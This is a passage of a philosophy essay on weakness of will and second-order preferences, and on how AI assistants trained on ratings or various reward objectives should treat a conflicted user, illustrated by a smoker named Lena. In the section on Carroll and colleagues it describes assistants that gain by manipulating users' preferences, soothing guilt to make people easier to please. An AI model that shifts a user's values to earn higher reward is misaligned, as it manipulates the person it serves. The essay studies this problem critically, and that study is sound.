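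*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) tested a case even closer to the hierarchical model, because it states the second-order preference outright. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate, acts on the feeling, and wishes he could stop having it. In the other, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, Jim believes in advancing his own race at the expense of others but sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally, and wishes he could stop.

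On Lewis's account, to value something is to desire to desire it, so neither Jim values what he feels drawn to. The 54 students in the experiment judged the two cases differently. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), they gave an average of 6.63 to the statement that the first Jim actually values discrimination, and 4.41 to the statement that the second actually values equality. Jim's second-order preference opposes his feelings equally in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Participants' ratings of his true self followed the same pattern.

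Judgments about weakness of will showed a similar pattern. In a story borrowed from earlier work, John is a professional assassin who concludes that he should quit, decides to do so, and then kills someone for the money anyway. In another version, he concludes that he should keep killing, but gives in to a feeling that it is wrong and looks for another job. John is akratic by Davidson's definition in both versions. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate whether John, or a thief in a parallel story, was weak-willed. The average rating was 5.73 when the man went back to crime against his better judgment, but only 2.74 when he gave in to the feeling that crime was wrong. This helps to explain why Holton and May found that the everyday notion of weakness of will is such a loose cluster.

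The influence of observers' moral views on their answers is better established than how much of it comes from beliefs about a true self. Newman and colleagues began their last experiment by telling some of the 570 participants that the man in the story was good deep down, and the rest that he was evil deep down. Overall, this shifted their later answers in the predicted direction, but the effect was small for weakness of will (0.16 standard deviations) and smaller still for valuing (0.10).

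### Training on other people's ratings

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. Suppose Lena writes that she wants a cigarette but feels she shouldn't have one. One answer helps her hold out, and another tells her to stop worrying and enjoy it. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the first answer, its value under the exponential rule (with *β* = 1) is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the second's. A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will encourage everyone in Lena's position to hold out.

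If only 40 of a different hundred raters prefer the first answer, the difference becomes −0.41 and the chatbot tells everyone to enjoy the cigarette. Lena's craving, judgment and second-order preference are the same in both cases. More ratings from the same kinds of people would make the 0.41 more precise but no more informative about Lena. Perhaps without anyone noticing, the raters are supplying the extra value, *w*, that a designer would otherwise have to give to quitting.

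That isn't always bad. If a real Jim asked a chatbot to help him get over his weakness for treating people equally, most raters would presumably prefer a refusal, and they would be right. A rater who thinks Jim's true self favors equality reaches the verdict that Sparks and Wright want from an Aristotelian AI, but she may believe she is only reporting what Jim wants. On matters where raters disagree, such as sex, religion or whether one cigarette matters, the same habit means that some users get other people's values presented as their own.

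Developers may be able to reduce this by changing what they ask. The students who disagreed with Lewis about what Jim values gave similar answers in both versions when asked whether his beliefs, or his feelings, drew him towards what he did. There were only 54 students, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests asking raters what the user craves and what she thinks she should do, and keeping both questions separate from whether an answer should support the craving or the judgment. Someone would still have to answer that last question, but they would do so explicitly.

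Users can also rate their own conversations, which avoids the problem of other people's values. The recommendation experiment suggests that it then matters a great deal whether the developer asks users how much they liked an answer or asks if it left them better off. Participants were also slightly more willing to return to the recommender that served their ideals, which gives some reason to doubt that people always go back to whatever tempts them.

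The same may not hold for chatbots, because they can argue. A reader who gives in to an article about a paternity scandal can still think that she should read something better, and give the article a low mark for that reason. A chatbot that tells Lena her guilt about smoking is childish may change what she thinks she should do. If it succeeds, she may smoke, feel better off, consider her time well spent and come back the next evening. Her ratings would then look the same as those of someone the chatbot had helped to quit.

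Ratings can mislead even when nobody has influenced the person's judgment. Suppose the Jim who believes in advancing his own race takes part in the news experiment. Out of fellow feeling, he actually wants to read a sympathetic article about a family of another race, but ideally he would want to read one in favor of discrimination. The second recommender gives him the article in favor of discrimination. He is less likely to click on it and enjoys it less, but he feels better off and thinks his time was well spent. His answers fit the published pattern exactly, and they are good evidence that he is conflicted and of which side he endorses. But anyone who thinks the first recommender served him better has to argue that he is wrong about race.

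## 2024 to 2026: Proposals for deciding which side an AI should support

A designer who doesn't want to argue with Jim about race might look for a rule that uses only Jim's own attitudes, including those he used to have or might come to have. Several recent proposals take this approach. Others add a standard that doesn't come from the person's preferences, as Sparks and Wright did with their account of the human good.

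### When the assistant can change what she wants

Carroll and colleagues start from a case much like Lena's. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximize her later satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up satisfied with a way of living that might have horrified her at the start.

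They describe such cases by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The standard model has states of the world, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the world, and one reward function. The extended version, a Dynamic Reward MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the AI's action *a* can change *θ* as well as the state of the world, *s*:

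T(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

This is the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to *θ*′. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Suppose Lena can be troubled about smoking or content with it. Each evening, the assistant can soothe her guilt, help her abstain or do nothing. If it soothes her, she is content the next evening, and otherwise she is troubled. The values are invented:

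| Action | Value to troubled Lena | Value to content Lena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soothe her guilt | −10 | 10 |
| Help her abstain | 5 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have in such a situation. If Lena starts out troubled and the assistant plans for five evenings, they give these results:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the assistant does | Main fault |
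| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Lena's on each evening | Soothes her | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Lena's at the end | Soothes her | Ignores all her earlier views |
| Initial reward | Lena's at the start | Helps her abstain | Can lock in whatever she starts with |
| Natural shifts reward | Lena's as she would have been without the AI | Helps her abstain | Can't improve on how she would have changed anyway |
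| Constrained real-time reward | Lena's on each evening, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Helps her abstain | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | Lena's this evening only | Helps her abstain | Overlooks later effects |
| Privileged reward | The version of Lena that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Leaves the hard choice to the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every Lena she could become | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

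With real-time reward, soothing her every evening is worth −10 + 4 × 10 = 30, and helping her abstain is worth 5 × 5 = 25. Over three evenings, the totals would be 10 and 15, so the assistant would help her abstain. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two reward functions, an AI that maximizes real-time reward will have an incentive to influence a person once it plans far enough ahead. This holds if the person's average reward after being influenced can be higher than any she could get without it. Short horizons are also unsafe, because a system that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later.

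Optimizing for initial reward seems to work well for Lena, but only because she starts out troubled. If she started out content, the assistant would soothe her every evening to keep her doubts from coming back. Satisfying someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

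ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From those, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. Troubled Lena objects to being soothed and content Lena objects to help with abstaining, so with these numbers only doing nothing qualifies. Content Lena's objection therefore prevents the assistant from helping troubled Lena, although in this example content Lena will never exist unless the assistant creates her.

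The arithmetic would be the same if Lena's guilt were a symptom of an illness and soothing her were a successful treatment. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing the story in their own examples, but not the mathematics, can make an influence look desirable. They conclude that the formal structure is sometimes not enough to identify the right objective. Knowing Lena's reward functions perfectly wouldn't help, because their analysis already assumes that knowledge.

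Like hyperbolic discounting, the formalism fits akrasia itself poorly, because it gives a person only one ranking at a time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can't express meta-preferences explicitly, because its reward functions don't assign values to changes from one reward function to another. Lena's objection to losing her guilt appears only as the −10 she gives to an evening of soothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

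### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a machine ethics workshop, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this formalism but object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it.

They divide preferences into four layers, which are short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Higher-order preferences about which motives should guide action belong to the identity layer. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences, and which it can only estimate. It may do so only by policies that respect five limits:

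- *Inner coherence*: the total conflict between her layers of preference stays below some tolerance.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she isn't too dissatisfied with how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the AI doesn't add to the factual errors that her preferences depend on.
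- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, but they differ from ordinary second-order preferences. Lena's wish to be rid of her craving is her own, whereas a designer imposes the five limits whether or not she shares them. If she wanted a treatment to cure her craving by Friday, the limit on the speed of change might forbid it.

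The coherence limit seems the most relevant to Lena, but Sparks and Wright's objection applies to it too. One of Kanwal and Tran's suggested measures of conflict is symmetric, so changing either side would lower it. In their own example, someone works long hours to support a family, but the hours undermine the family life they were meant to support. Kanwal and Tran suggest revising the goal about income, which favors the higher layer. That seems right, but the measured conflict would fall just as much if the person stopped caring about family life.

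Adding up the conflict over time can even count against quitting. Suppose Lena's conflict adds 4 points a week until it ends, quitting takes eight weeks, and easing her guilt takes two. The totals are 32 and 8, so with a tolerance of 20, the assistant may ease her guilt but may not help her quit. The limit on dissatisfaction doesn't correct this, because it uses her preferences at the end, when she would no longer feel guilty and so would have no complaint.

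The limit on influence would stop the assistant from talking Lena out of her guilt in one evening. Whether it would also stop the assistant from doing so gradually depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no intervention, curing her craving and easing her guilt both depart from it. Kanwal and Tran grant that this baseline is "insufficient" for cases like addiction, where leaving people alone can do harm, and they allow others, such as a human tutor in education. For Lena, the designer might use a good doctor or a therapist who specializes in excessive guilt. Choosing between them amounts to choosing a side, because the doctor would help her quit and the therapist might not.

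Epistemic integrity helps her more. Under this limit, the assistant may not tell her that twenty cigarettes a day are harmless, and it may correct her if she greatly overestimates the risk of one cigarette a year. But Kanwal and Tran restrict the limit to factual errors, so it doesn't cover an assistant that tells her she has no reason to feel guilty.

### The person she is and the person she wants to be

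A personal adviser could instead ask what kind of person Lena is trying to become. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, develops this idea for AI advisers that help people live better by their own standards. He prefers them to advisers with a built-in creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, because few people would choose a creed they didn't already accept, and because such an adviser could never learn from a user who came to disagree with its creed.

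Lang's adviser would maintain a digital duplicate of its user, which represents her as she is, and a model of her aspirational self, the person she wishes to be. It would build both from what she says about herself and perhaps from data about her behavior, and give the advice it predicted would most narrow the gap between them. Lena's duplicate smokes most evenings, while her aspirational self doesn't smoke. The aspirational model can also include how she wants to quit, for instance gradually, so the adviser needn't push her to stop overnight.

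Suppose the adviser reminds Lena that she wants to quit, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang considers three explanations:

1. The models were wrong. Perhaps she threw away her cigarettes because they were stale, and the adviser took it for a wish to quit.
2. The models were right, but her values have changed.
3. The models are still right, but she denies it because of akrasia or a lack of self-knowledge.

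If Lena is honest and knows herself well, "I never wanted to quit" points to the first explanation and "I no longer want to quit" to the second. In the third case, she says one or the other but is insincere or mistaken. An adviser that always accepts her latest account of herself will indulge her excuses, and one that always holds her to her original values will ignore real changes of mind. Lang calls these policies "chasing the horizon" and "dropping anchor", and the difficulty of choosing between them the Anchoring Problem.

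He takes his account of akrasia from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In the first kind, a visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but loving the mountains doesn't oppose loving Beethoven. In an *intrinsic* conflict, the person's values oppose each other directly, and she can't fully occupy one point of view while she sees things from the other. A committed vegetarian gives the taste of meat no weight when she thinks about whether to eat it, but she does give it weight when the smell of bacon tempts her.

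Callard calls the perspective a person endorses when she deliberates *dominant* and the other one *subordinate*. An akratic person cites her dominant perspective as what matters but acts on a reason from her subordinate one. Lena gets something from her cigarette, and refusing to count it when she deliberates doesn't stop it from moving her. Callard also thinks akratic and continent people try to act well *in spite of* their conflict, whereas an aspirant tries to resolve it by coming to appreciate a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. Lena is an aspirant if she takes evening walks that bore her because she hopes to become someone who enjoys them. The adviser can then help even continent Lena, who already abstains, with that aspiration.

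Lang concludes that the adviser should support the dominant perspective by default, because Lena endorses it when she deliberates, aspires to live up to it, and has often held it for a long time. But this support must be open to challenge, because a subordinate perspective may be the start of a better one, as with Huckleberry Finn's loyalty to Jim, and nobody's values could change if the dominant perspective always prevailed.

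Lang proposes deciding when a challenge succeeds through *co-reasoning*, a continuing conversation in which the adviser neither flatters the user nor decides for her. The adviser assumes Lena still holds the values she held last month unless something has changed. They owe each other reasons, and a sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser can't forbid her to smoke, but it can decline to delete "wants to quit" from its model of her. If the evidence is unclear, it makes no change and waits.

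Waiting lets the old model keep shaping the advice, but it still seems a reasonable default for someone who has explicitly asked for help, provided she can ignore the advice. The proposal is less clear about what an assistant should do when it has to act. Lang's adviser can tell Lena that smoking conflicts with her aspirations, but her household assistant must also decide whether to hand her the lighter.

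Even a fully personalized version of Lang's adviser needs a view about how values change that its user didn't supply. Lang considers letting each user choose the theory of akrasia that the adviser applies to them, but rejects the idea because the user could then revise the theory. The adviser would have to use its old test of value change to approve a new one, and approving the new test would take away the old test's authority, which the approval depended on.

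### Can a conversation tell a changed mind from an excuse?

*The Last Temptation of Claude*, a Cosmos Institute blog post about how AI tempts people to stop deliberating, distinguishes two forms of akrasia. In the post's example of the *clear-eyed* form, Lena thinks "I shouldn't smoke" while lighting a cigarette. In the *means-end* form, she still thinks she should be healthy but tells herself that one cigarette won't hurt, so that she doesn't have to see smoking it as a lapse.

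Co-reasoning handles the clear-eyed form well, because Lena still holds her earlier beliefs and her adviser can remind her of them. The means-end form is harder. Suppose Lena asks in March for help quitting, cuts down to one cigarette a week by June, and then says she no longer wants to quit. She may have thought it over and decided that giving up the last weekly cigarette isn't worth the effort. Or she may still believe she should quit but want to be left alone after a bad week.

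For cases like this, Lang suggests that the adviser ask Lena whether she used to want to quit, what she felt when it reminded her, why quitting no longer seems worthwhile, and whether other goals once seemed too demanding but turned out to be manageable. But in both versions of the story, Lena could truthfully answer that she has done the important part and that the rest is making her miserable. Lang admits that in the hardest cases, telling the two versions apart through conversation "seems almost hopeless". Requiring better reasons for sudden changes may also favor people who are good at making excuses over people who have sincerely changed their minds but can't explain why.

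Feelings could provide other evidence. Lang treats a sense of having betrayed oneself as a sign of akrasia, and a sense of estrangement from the old value as a sign that it has really changed, but he stresses that both signs are fallible. A smoker like Lena may go on feeling guilty for months because of her upbringing even though she has changed her mind, or she may feel no guilt because she has made an excuse that works.

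Asking her again at another time seems more promising. Suppose the adviser starts with even odds between a changed mind and an excuse. It estimates a 90 percent chance that she will say the same thing the next morning if she has changed her mind, and a 30 percent chance if she is making an excuse. The probability that she has changed her mind then rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent if she repeats it, and falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5 percent if she takes it back.

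A second morning would raise the 75 percent to 90 percent if the answers were independent, but they probably aren't, because an excuse that still convinces Lena after one night will probably convince her after two. The test also depends on Lena being more reliable in the morning. That may be true of a smoker who craves cigarettes only in the evening, but a heavily dependent smoker may crave one as soon as she wakes up.

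A different problem arises when a craving really changes someone's mind, as it did when Lena resolved on Sunday to quit but no longer saw the point by Tuesday. Her new judgment is sincere, so it isn't an excuse in Lang's sense. He asks users to justify the claim that their values have changed, but not the new values themselves. Under his proposal, the adviser should therefore update its model once Lena has shown that she no longer cares about quitting. To hold her to Sunday's resolution, it would need a view about which causes of change are bad.

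The adviser's questions may also influence the answer. Lang discusses evidence that people give machines too much authority, and he worries that users will accept false claims about themselves that then come true. If the adviser tells Lena she is only making an excuse, she may come to believe it and return to a goal she had outgrown. Lang suggests that the adviser speak cautiously by default, and points out that friends and advertisers influence us too.

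Co-reasoning can therefore catch some excuses, especially brief ones and those that conflict with a long record. Its mistakes do fairly little harm as long as the adviser only gives advice. But even a perfect diagnosis would show only what Lena values, and the Jim who believes in advancing his own race sincerely values something terrible. Under the default, the adviser would help him overcome his sense of equality.

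Lang gives three replies to a similar worry about an aspiring eugenicist. Designers could accept such cases as a drawback of a useful technology. They could exclude values that a society considers unacceptable, though Huck's society accepted slavery. Or they could hope that honest self-examination tends to weaken bad values. The last reply is attractive, but it is an empirical claim, and Lang supports it with a general argument rather than evidence about advisers or their users.

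### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, proposes that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its social role instead of matching its user's preferences. On this view, a program that takes orders for a tobacconist should sell Lena cigarettes, but a coaching app that she installed to help her quit should not. Neither program has to work out which Lena is the real one, because she and other people already know what each program is for.

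According to the paper, developers already work this way more than they admit. They describe training on human ratings as alignment with people's preferences, but they usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. The raters' answers are evidence of how well the chatbot meets those standards, not of what they personally want.

Roles help less with a general-purpose assistant, whose job could include buying cigarettes and booking an appointment at a clinic. For this role, the paper sketches the ideal of a good assistant:

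- It doesn't presume to be certain about what the person prefers or values.
- When a choice is hard because neither option is clearly better, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know the answer.
- It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change in acceptable ways without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm them.

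If abstaining expresses one of Lena's values, the third point lets the assistant support her abstaining when she asks for a cigarette at nine in the evening. It also counts against talking her out of her guilt just because that is easier. These answers are sensible and don't depend on second-order preferences having special authority.

But they depend on classifying Lena's conflict first. If she is torn between a healthy life and a carefree one, the second point may apply instead, and the assistant should stay neutral. Her guilt may also be a leftover that expresses none of her values, in which case the third point gives it no priority. The ideal covers how the assistant should treat values and hard choices, but not how to determine whether Lena's smoking involves a value, a hard choice or both.

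The ideal also rules out manipulation without defining it, and the paper acknowledges that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. It leaves such standards to be negotiated by the people they affect. That is a fair way to choose rules for everyone's assistants, and it would stop a single company from deciding alone. But Lena's doctor and her most easygoing friend could both take part, and they would probably disagree about her.

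### Telling values from cravings

Perhaps the assistant needs a better description of what a value is. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preference orderings mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. An ordering that puts smoking above abstaining looks the same whatever produced it. The usual fixes include ignoring choices made under addiction, correcting preferences for bias, and adding preferences about preferences. They argue that each fix needs normative concepts from outside the preference framework, for example to decide which conditions make a choice unreliable.

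One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should have. One restriction is that a value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else, so acquiring wealth wouldn't count. A model can also require a value to be connected to real situations or practices, or to prove beneficial from many points of view.

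In Moral Graph Elicitation, an existing method, a chatbot interviews people about difficult choices and asks what they pay attention to when choosing. One topic was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot looks for the considerations behind people's views, such as whether an answer is kind or supportive. A list of preferences might record only that some people want ChatGPT to recommend having the baby and others don't.

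An assistant could learn a lot about Lena from an interview like this. If she thinks about having enough breath to play with her niece, abstaining is connected with something she cares about. If she thinks only about what her mother would say, her guilt looks more like social pressure. Her craving probably wouldn't count as a value in either case. But suppose she smokes with an old friend on the balcony, and those evenings are among the best parts of her week. Friendship is surely part of living well. The assistant can separate the friendship from the nicotine, and might suggest tea instead, but the shared cigarette may be part of Lena's pleasure. A model that excludes addictions still needs a way to decide how much of the evening's value comes from the addiction.

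Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish improvements in people's values from mere changes. A new value can be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. Honesty and tact may conflict, for example, but respect for the other person can explain when each matters more. Lena might replace both "never give in" and "stop worrying" with "look after myself without punishing myself". That value would support quitting if she smokes twenty cigarettes a day and forgiving herself if she smokes once a year.

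This is a better test of change than Lena's satisfaction at the end, because it depends on what the new value gets right that the old one missed. An assistant that only wore down her guilt would fail it. But Lena and her doctor could both apply the test and disagree. Lena might conclude that her old concern for health left too little room for spontaneity, while her doctor thinks she now neglects her lungs. Edelman and colleagues say that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also want the models to remain neutral between visions of a good life, which limits how much the models can settle when Lena's conflict is between two such visions.

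### Principles written in plain language

Developers can also write down which side a model should support. In Constitutional AI, for example, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. OpenAI's Model Spec also describes the desired behavior in ordinary language. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and criticize it for not specifying how the values are structured or how they relate to each other.

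They illustrate the problem with a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A principle like "be helpful to users" could support giving the answers, which would help the student pass, or refusing, which would help the student learn. It could also support explaining the ideas without giving the answers. The same principle could lead Lena's assistant to hand her the lighter, help her quit or comfort her. Adding "but be safe" would favor helping her quit, though it might also make the assistant lecture someone who smokes once a year.

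Edelman and colleagues argue that asking the user what she means doesn't fully solve this, because the model still has no criteria for an adequate account of her values. They add that in a long conversation it becomes hard to separate what a user would have said herself from suggestions she merely accepted. Lang's co-reasoning also has this problem because it relies on long conversations.

The criticism is fair for principles as vague as "be helpful", but a written guideline can be much more specific. A developer could write that when a user has calmly asked for help resisting something, the assistant should remind her of that request before helping her give in, and let her decide. Lena's assistant could follow that rule without a formal model of her values. People could also read the rule and object to it, which they can't easily do when a preference for one side is hidden in a reward function.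 The rule would still need exceptions, because the Jim who wants to stop treating people equally could also calmly ask for reminders.
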